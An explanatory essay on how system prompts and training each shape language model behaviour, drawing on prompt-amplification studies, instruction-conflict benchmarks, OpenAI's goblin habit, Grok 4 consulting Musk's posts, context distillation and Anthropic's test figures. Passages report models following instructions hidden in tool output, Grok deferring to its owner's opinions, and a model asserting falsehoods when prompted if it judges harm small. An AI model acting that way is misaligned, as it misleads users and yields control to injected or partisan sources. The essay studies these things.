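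This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 100 questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. An order to refuse requests about violence or hacking has little to do when someone asks about geography, so a small effect is what one would expect even from a model that obeys it perfectly. A fair test would use requests that the order actually covers. The correlation of 0.997, for its part, only concerns where and how much the activations moved. Two prompts could push a model in opposite directions and still produce the same profile. (The permissive prompt is also one of the four in the safety average.)

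The results also provide little evidence about today's products. The open models date mostly from 2024, and the prompts are one or two sentences long. Claude Opus 5's July prompt is more than 300 times as long as the study's average safety prompt. Usama and Chang tested no prompt from a deployed assistant, and Anthropic found a considerable effect on safety when it compared Opus 5 with and without its production prompt.

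That effect may partly be general caution. The main finding of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) is stated in its title. Response bias is a model's overall readiness to refuse, and discriminability is its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A prompt that mainly makes a model readier to refuse will prevent some harmful replies but also cause more needless refusals.

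### Turning up the strength of a prompt

A persona prompt can alter half of a model's layers and still fail to produce the persona. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model playing a six-year-old that answers 1,538 degrees Celsius when a user asks for the melting point of iron. They attribute this to post-training, which rewards a model for being knowledgeable, articulate and helpful, and so gives it a disposition that works against the prompt.

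Their method strengthens the prompt without retraining. At each token, the model runs twice on the same conversation, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The difference between the two sets of logits is what the custom prompt contributes. The method adds a multiple of that difference:

p_α = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

Here z_sys and z_def are the logits under the custom and default prompts, and α is the strength. At α = 0, the model behaves as it normally would under the custom prompt. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability under the custom prompt by the ratio p_sys/p_def raised to the power α, then rescales the results to add up to one.

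Suppose only two continuations are possible in the iron example. Under the six-year-old prompt, the exact figure has a probability of 0.6 and "really, really hot" has 0.4. Under the default prompt, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With α = 1, the exact figure gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and the childish answer gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The six-year-old prompt alone had raised the childish answer from 0.1 to 0.4, which still left it less likely than the exact figure.

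Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The clearest results come from grade-school math problems that the models had to answer in the role of a strong or a weak student. With ordinary prompting, Qwen-2.5-14B got 92.5% right as the strong student and 91% as the weak one, so the instruction to be weak made almost no difference. At α = 1, the weak student's score fell to 31.5%, while the strong student's barely changed, at 90%. At α = 2, the weak student scored 11% and the strong student 75.5%. The prompt was already shifting the model toward the weak student's role, but the model's trained tendency to answer correctly had outweighed that effect.

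The strength of that habit varies between models. Without any amplification, Olmo-3.1-32B scored 89% as the strong student and 19% as the weak one, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5% and 43%. The three Qwen models' scores hardly differed between the roles. The families ranked in the same order in Usama and Chang's study, where prompts altered the most layers in OLMo, somewhat fewer in the larger Llama models and the fewest in Qwen. Three families are too few to establish a link, and some of the model versions differed between the two studies, but the link would be worth testing.

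Instructions that a helpful assistant would follow anyway needed less amplification. On a test of checkable constraints, such as length and format, α = 1 raised strict accuracy by 1 to 8.5 points, depending on the model. At α = 2, accuracy was lower than at α = 1 in all five models and below the starting level in four.

The main drawback was that an assistant restricted to one subject also declined questions it was supposed to answer. With ordinary prompting, Llama-3.1-8B declined only 17.9% of off-topic questions and accepted 98.9% of legitimate ones. At α = 2 it declined 80.7% of off-topic questions but accepted only 43.9% of legitimate ones. Acceptance fell in all five models, although Dong and colleagues describe it as stable. They had more success when they replaced the default prompt with a description of the behavior they wanted to avoid, an assistant that answers everything regardless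 of its role. With this contrast and α = 3, Llama accepted 96.2% of legitimate questions and declined 62.8% of plainly off-topic ones, but it still declined under 5% of the off-topic questions that testers had disguised.

The method roughly doubles the computation for each reply and requires access to the logits. A company can apply it to its own models, but an operator who receives only finished text through an API cannot.

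### Which instruction wins in a conflict

Tests of adherence usually pair a system prompt with a user message that conflicts with it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues collected 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing in the past tense and writing in the present tense, and checked the replies with a program. When given only one instruction, each of the eight open models followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one instruction from a pair and the user's message contained the other, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

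A high share could reflect a preference for whichever instruction comes first, rather than for the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore also put both instructions in the user's message and compared the results. Moving the first instruction to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often. It had almost no effect on Gemma-3-27B, the model without a separate system role. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed the instruction 15 to 29 points less often when it came from the system prompt.

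Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest share, 10%. Yet a classifier trained on its activations just before the reply predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only which instructions and phrasings were involved. On four of the conflicts, adding a suitable pattern to the activations raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The model can evidently do what the system prompt asks, and better training might change its usual tendency to follow the user instead. Llama also did much better than the Qwen models at playing a weak student, so a model that readily takes on a persona may still give way when the user objects.

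More recent commercial models do better. In *IH-Benchmark*, a study for the company HiddenLayer, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 configurations of open and closed models. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open ones 78.6%. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 reached 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and the open Qwen 3 235B only 60.4%. Models did worse when instructions were hidden in tool output, sticking to the user's task 69.6% of the time on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time.

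The type of rule made a large difference. Models kept to limits on topic and opinion in 93.8% of conflicts, and to format rules in 84.5%. If adherence depended on how many layers an instruction alters, format rules should hold better than limits on topic and opinion. The models and prompts differ from Usama and Chang's, but the result is another reason not to read their figures as a measure of obedience. Models followed rules about tool permissions least often. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%.

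The wording of a rule also affected how often it held. McCauley and colleagues tested 99 conflicts at several levels of strictness. A plain statement of the rule held 78.3% of the time, and adding clauses that closed off exceptions and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. When a third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the score fell to 85.0%. A reply then had to meet two requirements to pass, so the drop does not mean that models broke the original rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, probably in large part because it refused in its own words.

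The training tasks of Guo and colleagues combine up to six simple constraints, and their model learned to satisfy these almost every time. Production prompts contain many more rules, and one like the prompt for Opus 5 has dozens. If a model followed each of 50 rules 98% of the time, and its lapses were independent, it would follow all 50 in only about 36% of replies (0.98 to the power of 50). Most rules have no bearing on a given reply, so the problem is milder in practice, but even small failure rates produce many lapses in a product with millions of users.

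Long conversations are harder to assess because both benchmarks use a single user message. A model that follows its prompt in the first exchange may not follow it in the fiftieth. Anthropic adds reminders to long chats, which suggests that it expects models to follow the prompt less closely over time, but it has not published figures on how much the reminders help.

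## Prompts that correct trained habits

A company that dislikes something its model does can train the model further or add a line to the system prompt. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, posted the Claude 3 prompt on X in March 2024. She explained that a system prompt gives the model live information, such as the date, and lets Anthropic adjust behavior after training, "until the next finetune" (the next round of training). *What makes Claude Claude?* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduces her explanation.

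According to Askell, Claude 3 was a bit more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones, even when both were within the mainstream. Anthropic therefore added a line to the system prompt telling it to help people express any view that many others hold. That line made the model too inclined to see two sides to positions outside the mainstream, so Anthropic added another to correct this.

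In a later interview, included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Askell called system prompts a "less robust but faster" way of solving problems than training. For example, Claude had picked up a habit in training of starting its replies with "Certainly". Askell wrote a line forbidding this and other openings, such as "Of course" and "Absolutely", because the model would otherwise have switched to one of those. Anthropic later fixed the habit in training and deleted the line. Askell also explained that when she writes "never", she aims for the model to break the rule in perhaps 2% of replies instead of 20 or 30%.

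Anthropic described the same division in a later account of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. It uses both the system prompt and reinforcement learning, and it ran the tests in that account without the prompt to see what the model tends to do by itself. In the longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 56% of the time and its successor Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time. No prompt can explain that gain. (The 69% for Opus 5 without a prompt may come from a different set of conversations.)

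Training can overshoot, though, and the developer then has to wait for another model to correct it. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more against users. Asked to continue old conversations in which an earlier Claude model may have flattered the user, Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5. But testers sometimes found its pushback excessive, and Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5.

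### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a prompt correcting a trained habit began with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a former option that put its own instructions in the context when users chose it. The instructions described an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models to adopt this personality by rewarding replies that suited it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors about creatures.

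The first clear signs of the habit came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include them in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

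Mentions of goblins jumped more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many per reply as in other replies. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, which could explain part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex to compare replies with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The Nerdy reward tended to score the replies containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

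OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context. During training, though, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, starting from a much lower level. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, probably made the habit worse, because developers often reuse a model's own replies as examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

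OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. This is the clearest sign that the habit was in the weights, since it appeared without a prompt that encouraged it.

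Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that forbids talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appears twice.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing overall, although it does not isolate the reward as the cause. Something else in training could have raised the use of creature words in both conditions. Training the same model again without the reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such run. Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, a later decline would not show which mattered more. OpenAI also gives no figures for how well the Codex instruction works.

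### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Within two days, users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he reproduced this at the first attempt by asking whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and allowing one word for the answer. In its visible reasoning, Grok noted that it had no personal opinions and that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

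According to Gizmodo, the data scientist Jeremy Howard had asked the same question and received the same answer after Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages. In another user's session, however, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango.

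No one seems to have instructed Grok to look for Musk's views. When Willison asked for its system prompt, Grok repeated a text with an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Neither that text nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. A model can leave things out when it recites its prompt, but xAI later gave the same explanation Willison had guessed. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and because it could identify itself as Grok 4, built by xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

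The prompt played a small part by identifying the model at the start as Grok 4, built by xAI. The knowledge that Musk owns the company, and the tendency to treat an owner's views as a guide, must have come from training. Willison also asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. Grok then exceeded the one-word limit, ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. He tried this only once, but the result fits the explanation, because the question was no longer about Grok's own opinion.

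xAI responded first with a prompt. By July 13 it had added a comment there, saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. Two days later it announced the line requiring "independent analysis", which tells Grok not to base its responses on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In its statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, xAI described the new lines as mitigation and gave no figures on how often the searches continued.

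Musk was pessimistic about what prompts could achieve, though he was talking about a different problem. Days before the release of Grok 4, the Grok account on X had praised Hitler. On July 12, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both such posts and what he considered left-wing bias. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative reproduces the post). He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

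A few hours of one man's editing is weak evidence, and Musk had an interest in blaming the training data. After investigating, xAI had blamed instructions for the Hitler posts, so the prompt clearly had a strong effect on Grok's politics. Musk seems to have had trouble controlling that effect, since a line strong enough to overcome one tendency could push the model well past the point he wanted. Dong and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they amplified prompts.

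### Training a prompt into the weights

A company can also do the reverse and train a prompt's effect into the model. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method, context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had written a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved a plain language model's behavior, but it took up space in the context and used computation on every request. They wanted a model that would behave the same way without the prompt.

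The method starts with two copies of the model. One keeps its original weights and receives the prompt, C, followed by a passage of ordinary text, X. The other receives only the passage, and training adjusts its weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ stands for the probabilities that the original copy assigns and p_θ for those of the copy in training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

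D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible continuations x. It is zero when the two sets agree, and it grows when q gives a low probability to a continuation that is likely under p.

Suppose only a polite and a curt continuation are possible. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the prompt, and 0.4 and 0.6 without it. At the start of training, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. Once training has moved the second copy's probabilities without the prompt to 0.75 and 0.25, the copy is nearly as polite as the original model is with the prompt, and the divergence is only about 0.007.

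Context distillation trains a model to respond as though the prompt came first, whereas ordinary training on the prompt's text makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. Training on the list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, so it will continue the count if someone starts one, but it won't predict 64 without that cue.

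Distillation came close to matching the prompt on many tests, though not all. In models with at least 12 billion parameters, it reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. Paid testers who chatted with both versions preferred the one with the prompt about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation loses something. The experiments are also old. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, and the prompt consisted of examples rather than the rules a company would write today.

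In the interview, Askell said that the behavior produced by any system prompt could be distilled back into a model in a similar way. Distillation would not help with facts that change too often, such as today's date, or apply to only one product, such as a bank's opening hours. Distilled behavior is also harder to undo, and it appears in every product that uses the model, including those whose operators may not want it.

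The goblins may be an accidental case of the same thing. If some of the creature-filled training examples for GPT-5.5 were produced with the Nerdy prompt and OpenAI stored them without it, the model learned to sound Nerdy without the prompt. OpenAI does not give enough detail about the examples to show whether this happened.

When a company distills a prompted behavior into the model's weights, the instruction disappears from the published prompt but the behavior stays. A company that shortens its prompt may therefore be steering its model as much as before, through training that outsiders cannot inspect.

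### What a prohibition reveals

Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something very stupid. He writes that a prompt can often be read as a list of what the model used to do before someone told it to stop. Reading the prompt this way led to a correct prediction about the goblins. On April 28, 2026, the day before OpenAI explained the goblin mentions, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that prompts are usually as short as possible, so he assumed GPT-5.5 "would otherwise mention goblins a lot". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces the post.

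Askell's method supports the same reading, because every line written this way responds to a known failure. In December 2024 she advised prompt writers to start with messages where the model's default behavior is wrong and find wording that fixes it. They should then look for messages where the model misapplies the new wording, revise it, and repeat (Willison quotes the steps).

But the failure may not come from training. Askell once tried to make Claude more neutral by asking it to be objective, and it began telling users how objective it was. A later draft of the prompt told it not to claim objectivity. An outsider reading that instruction would probably have thought it corrected a trained habit, but an earlier draft had caused the problem. A prompt's wording can also mislead readers. The Claude 3 prompt told the model not to mention its instructions unless they were relevant, which looks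 like an attempt at secrecy. Askell said that extracting the prompt was trivial, and that the line was there to stop Claude from "excitedly telling you about its system prompt at every opportunity".

Other prohibitions protect the company or follow from a policy. The Fable 5.1 prompt bans the words "genuinely" and "honestly", which Willison connects with a common complaint about Claude's style. It also bans song lyrics. The first rule corrects a habit and the second probably limits legal risk, but readers cannot tell this from the form of the rules. The lyrics rule suggests that the model can reproduce lyrics, but not that it does so unasked.

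Even the date on which a rule appears can be misleading. The leaked search instructions for Claude 4, from May 2025, banned lyrics in any form and barred the model from ever admitting to copyright infringement. If the leaked copy is accurate, Anthropic had the lyrics rule more than a year before the music publishers' lawsuit that seemed, from the timing, to have prompted it, and only later extended the rule to the core prompt.

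Some lines in system prompts concern events that the model cannot have learned habits about. One line in the Fable 5 notice that Willison quotes tells Claude not to deny that the suspension happened. This may be just a precaution, and at most it suggests that Claude has a general tendency to dispute unfamiliar news.

Instructions can also stay in a prompt after the habits they corrected are gone. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked two Anthropic employees what they had cut from the prompt of the company's coding agent. Thariq Shihipar said that models from around the time of Opus 4 had worked better with many examples, but that these were holding back newer models. The team also removed many "do not do this" instructions because Claude followed them so strongly that it became confused when a user asked for something else. The team kept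 the full prompt for older models. Before the cuts, a reader could therefore have found instructions in the prompt that reflected the behavior of earlier Claude models more than that of the newest.

OpenAI reports, in guidance for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66%. Companies therefore have a reason to delete lines they no longer need, but the Claude Code prompt shows that they may not do so promptly.

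Comparing the prompts of different models can help identify which ones had a habit. Willison found that the published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in the description of the model and one full stop. Because the prohibitions were identical, readers can't tell from them which model had a given habit, or whether both did. The ban on "genuinely" is more informative because it applies to only some Claude models.

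The absence of a line from a prompt is weaker evidence about a model's habits than its presence. Claude 3.7's prompt included an instruction to number each letter when counting the letters in a word, which Anthropic dropped for Claude 4. Sonnet 4 then counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly with and without the app's prompt, which suggests that it no longer needed the instruction. Anthropic also dropped the line about quoting a puzzle's premises, but Sonnet 4 still failed the surgeon riddle. Anthropic may have removed that line because it did not help.

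To find out what a prohibition does, someone has to remove it and see what changes. Outsiders can rarely do this with a consumer app because they cannot edit the company's prompt. OpenAI made the goblin prohibition easy to test by publishing a short command that deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from the instructions and then starts Codex with GPT-5.5.

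## Measuring how much behavior comes from the prompt

To test the effect of OpenAI's rule against mentioning goblins, a programmer can give GPT-5.5 the same task in Codex with and without the rule and count the mentions. The same kind of comparison can measure the effect of a whole system prompt, but the tester first has to decide which behavior to count, which questions to ask, and what to compare the result with.

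### Two effects

Let B(m, s) be the rate of a behavior for model m under system prompt s. This is the share of replies that show the behavior when m answers a given set of questions with s in its context. The effect of the prompt is the difference between having it and not having it:

prompt effect = B(m, s) − B(m, none)

The effect of training compares two models, m₁ and m₂, under one prompt:

training effect = B(m₂, s) − B(m₁, s)

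A prompt swap measures the first effect, or compares two prompts on one model. Line ablation, which Anthropic has used on its own prompts, measures the effect of a single line. Both methods count what appears in replies, whereas Usama and Chang measured the share of layers altered inside their models.

The choice of questions can determine the result. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about a simple sum in dozens of phrasings, 20 times each. The model answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A tester who used only one of these phrasings would measure an error rate of either 100% or zero.

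Measuring a prompt's effect also requires enough replies. A behavior that occurs in 10% of replies has a 12% chance of not appearing in a sample of 20. With 100 replies under each prompt and rates near 50%, the 95% margin on the difference between the rates is about 14 points either way. Reducing that margin to below 3 points takes around 2,500 replies per prompt. Most examples that circulate on social media are single replies, which can show that a behavior is possible but give little evidence of how a prompt changes its rate.

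The position of a text in the context can also change its effect. In a test by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, some models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system prompt, while others followed it less often. For a comparison to be fair, the prompt should therefore be in the same position as in the product.

### Why there is no single percentage

Suppose a company has been running a model without a system prompt. One day it switches to a new model and adds a prompt that asks for a playful tone. The share of replies containing an emoji rises from 10% to 80%. To find out why, the company tests all four combinations, with these invented results:

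| | No system prompt | Playful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 30% | 80% |

The total rise is 70 points, from 10% to 80%. If the company counts the prompt first, the prompt adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%) and the new training adds 60 (from 20% to 80%). If it counts the training first, the training adds 20 points (from 10% to 30%) and the prompt adds 50 (from 30% to 80%). The prompt's share of the rise is therefore 14% if counted first and 71% if counted second, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

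The two effects interact, which means that the size of one depends on the other. The interaction is what remains after adding up the separate effects:

80 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 40 points

These 40 points appear only when the new model and the playful prompt are combined. If the new model had used emoji in 40% of replies under the prompt, the interaction would have been zero. The prompt would then have added 10 points and the training 20, whichever changed first, and it would make sense to credit the prompt with a third of the rise.

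One way to get a single figure is to average the prompt's contribution across the two orders, which gives it 30 of the 70 points, or 43%. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide credit or costs among partners. But the company could not use it to predict the effect of a change. Removing the prompt from the new model would lower the rate by 50 points, and putting the old model back under the prompt would lower it by 60. Those drops total 110 points, although the rate starts at only 80%.

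Interactions like this are normal, because training also determines how strongly a model responds to prompts. For instance, Dong and colleagues' student prompts barely changed Qwen-2.5-14B's scores but greatly changed Olmo-3.1-32B's. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, also responds to some system prompts differently from recent Claude models. It more often asserts something false when a system prompt asks it to, if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm.

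It is also hard to say how much of an assistant's behavior comes from training. A tester can remove a prompt, but a model without any training produces nonsense, and one that has only been pretrained may not answer the question at all. A tester can, however, find out how a particular behavior changes when a particular prompt or piece of training changes.

### Grok under successive prompts

The New York Times published a prompt-swap experiment in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API and ran the questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used for the public version on X. The prompts probably came from the repository that xAI had opened that May.

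One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, it replied that data linked the left to more violent incidents.

By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, a data visualization site. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* says an update just after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July shifted the answers sharply to the left, until a reversal a few days later.

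If the reporters used one Grok model throughout, as The Decoder's description suggests, then only the prompt changed, and training cannot explain these differences. The test may still not reproduce exactly what people on X saw, because xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and the public bot may have changed models in the same weeks.

The overall count is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The division by subject is harder to attribute to chance, and some answers changed completely. On July 8, Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite". By July 11, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Counting only the direction of each change gives such a reversal the same weight as a slight change of emphasis,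 so the count does not show how large the prompts' effect was.

The Times saw the leftward third as a sign of the limits Musk faces in altering Grok. That seems right about his control, but it does not mean that the prompts had no effect on social issues. If a trained disposition had simply resisted them, those answers would have stayed where they were instead of moving left. A more likely explanation is that xAI's instructions did not name positions. An order to be politically incorrect, or not to trust the mainstream media blindly, leaves the model to work out what this implies for taxes or for abortion, and it does so with what it learned in training. xAI could presumably have dictated an answer on abortion, but then it would have needed a line for every such question. (Some of the movement may also be ordinary variation between runs.)

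The reporters also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant comes from deliberate editorial choices. This comparison is the closest the test comes to B(m, none). It supports the conclusion if both versions ran on the same model. However, the business version's prompt may not have been quite empty, because xAI inserts its own short texts when businesses use Grok through the API.

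### Claude with and without its production prompt

Anthropic can make cleaner comparisons because it has both the model and the full prompt. Its safety tests of Opus 5 left some doubt about the prompt's effect, since the API figures combined runs with and without thinking. Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, always thinks before it replies. Anthropic also switched off the extra monitoring it uses in production. The prompt is therefore the main known difference between the two settings in these results for Fable 5.1:

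| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, near-final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 99.53% ± 0.08 |
| Single harmless requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% ± 0.06 |
| Risky requests about disordered eating: harmless replies | 95.69% ± 0.96 | 99.43% ± 0.36 |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |
| Conversations about child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% ± 6 | 100% |
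| Conversations about elections: appropriate throughout | 90% ± 5 | 88% ± 6 |

For the conversations, Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. Each topic had its own grading rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between topics. The gains of 34 points for self-harm and 16 for child safety therefore do not prove that the prompt is twice as effective on self-harm. The prompt clearly helped with both topics, but there is no sign that it helped with elections.

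The two-point drop on elections is well within the noise. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, yet without a prompt they scored 88% and 93% on the same election test. Either chance or Fable 5's classifiers must have caused that gap.

A small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference in failures. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to 5.33% of the single harmful requests without the prompt and 0.47% with it, a reduction by a factor of 11. For a company with millions of users, the relative reduction may be more relevant than the difference in points. The prompt also made the model refuse about one harmless request in 300 that it would otherwise have answered.

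These figures also include a real case of the interaction in the emoji example. Without a prompt, Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 96.34% of single harmful requests, compared with 94.67% for Fable 5.1. On claude.ai the order was reversed, with 98.54% for Opus 5 and 99.53% for Fable 5.1. Both gaps are larger than the stated margins, so which model is safer on this measure depends on whether it is used through the bare API or the app.

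The reversal can't be attributed to training alone, because the two models probably ran under different prompts on claude.ai. Much of Fable 5.1's weakness on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one test it declined to name a dose for an injection but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. The published Fable 5.1 prompt has specific rules about what to say on drugs, so the model's larger gain may come from a prompt fitted to its weak points. The Opus 5 figures for the API also include runs without thinking.

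The ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5 reversed in the same way on self-harm. Opus 5 scored higher without a system prompt (69% to 58%) but lower on claude.ai (90% to 100%). The margins of error here are as wide as 14 points, so the 11-point gap without a prompt could easily be chance.

In the test of political even-handedness, the prompt seems to have masked an improvement from training. Anthropic gave the models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and had another Claude model judge whether both sides got equally good answers. Without a prompt, the score rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, mainly because the newer model treated requests for political humor and persuasion more equally. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. On claude.ai, where the prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent Claude models. The better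 training therefore matters mostly to operators whose prompts don't include such instructions.

Training and the system prompt can also encourage the same behavior. Fable 5.1's prompt forbids the model to suggest holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, but even without a prompt, the model was already less likely than its predecessor to suggest this. If a tester removed the rule and saw little change, that would not show that models ignore such rules, because training might have made this one nearly redundant.

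The prompt probably has larger effects in these tests than in ordinary use, because Anthropic adds instructions where its tests find weaknesses. Before the launch of Fable 5.1, reviewers noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief. Anthropic added an instruction against describing self-harm as effective, which it says partly solved the problem. If Anthropic used the same test conversations to find a weakness and to measure the fix, the score on claude.ai will make the prompt look somewhat more effective than it is. The results are also weak evidence about subjects such as cooking or spreadsheets, for which the prompt has few specific instructions.

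### When other safeguards change too

In its earlier report on Fable 5, from June 2026, Anthropic credited updates to the claude.ai prompt with largely addressing weaknesses on self-harm and child safety. But it ran the tests with the model's classifiers active, along with the mechanism that hands some requests to another model, so the difference between the API and claude.ai scores can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

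Comparing the two reports still hints at the system prompt's effect. Fable 5 gave harmless replies to 98.51% of single harmful requests on claude.ai in the June report and 99.54% in the September report. Without a system prompt, it scored 96.94% in both. A revised prompt would explain why only the claude.ai figure changed. However, Anthropic attributes changes in old scores to routine test updates, and it may have used different safeguards the second time it ran the claude.ai test. It described the June results as a snapshot because prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from models.

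Anthropic runs many of its tests either with a system prompt or without one, but not both. It runs its test of malicious requests to Claude Code with that product's system prompt, and its test of social stereotypes without one. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious coding requests, but because the test included the system prompt, this result does not show how many the model would have refused without it.

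### Searching for trained habits

Safety tests cover problems the company already has in mind. Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a tool that searches for unintended habits that models learn in training. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate sets, such as one for coding and another for refusals. A model may learn to react to an accidental feature of a set, such as its formal vocabulary, rather than the kind of request the set was meant to represent. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. In one of their examples, a parent tells Claude Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking a son in his room, and the model treats the message as an amusing riddle.

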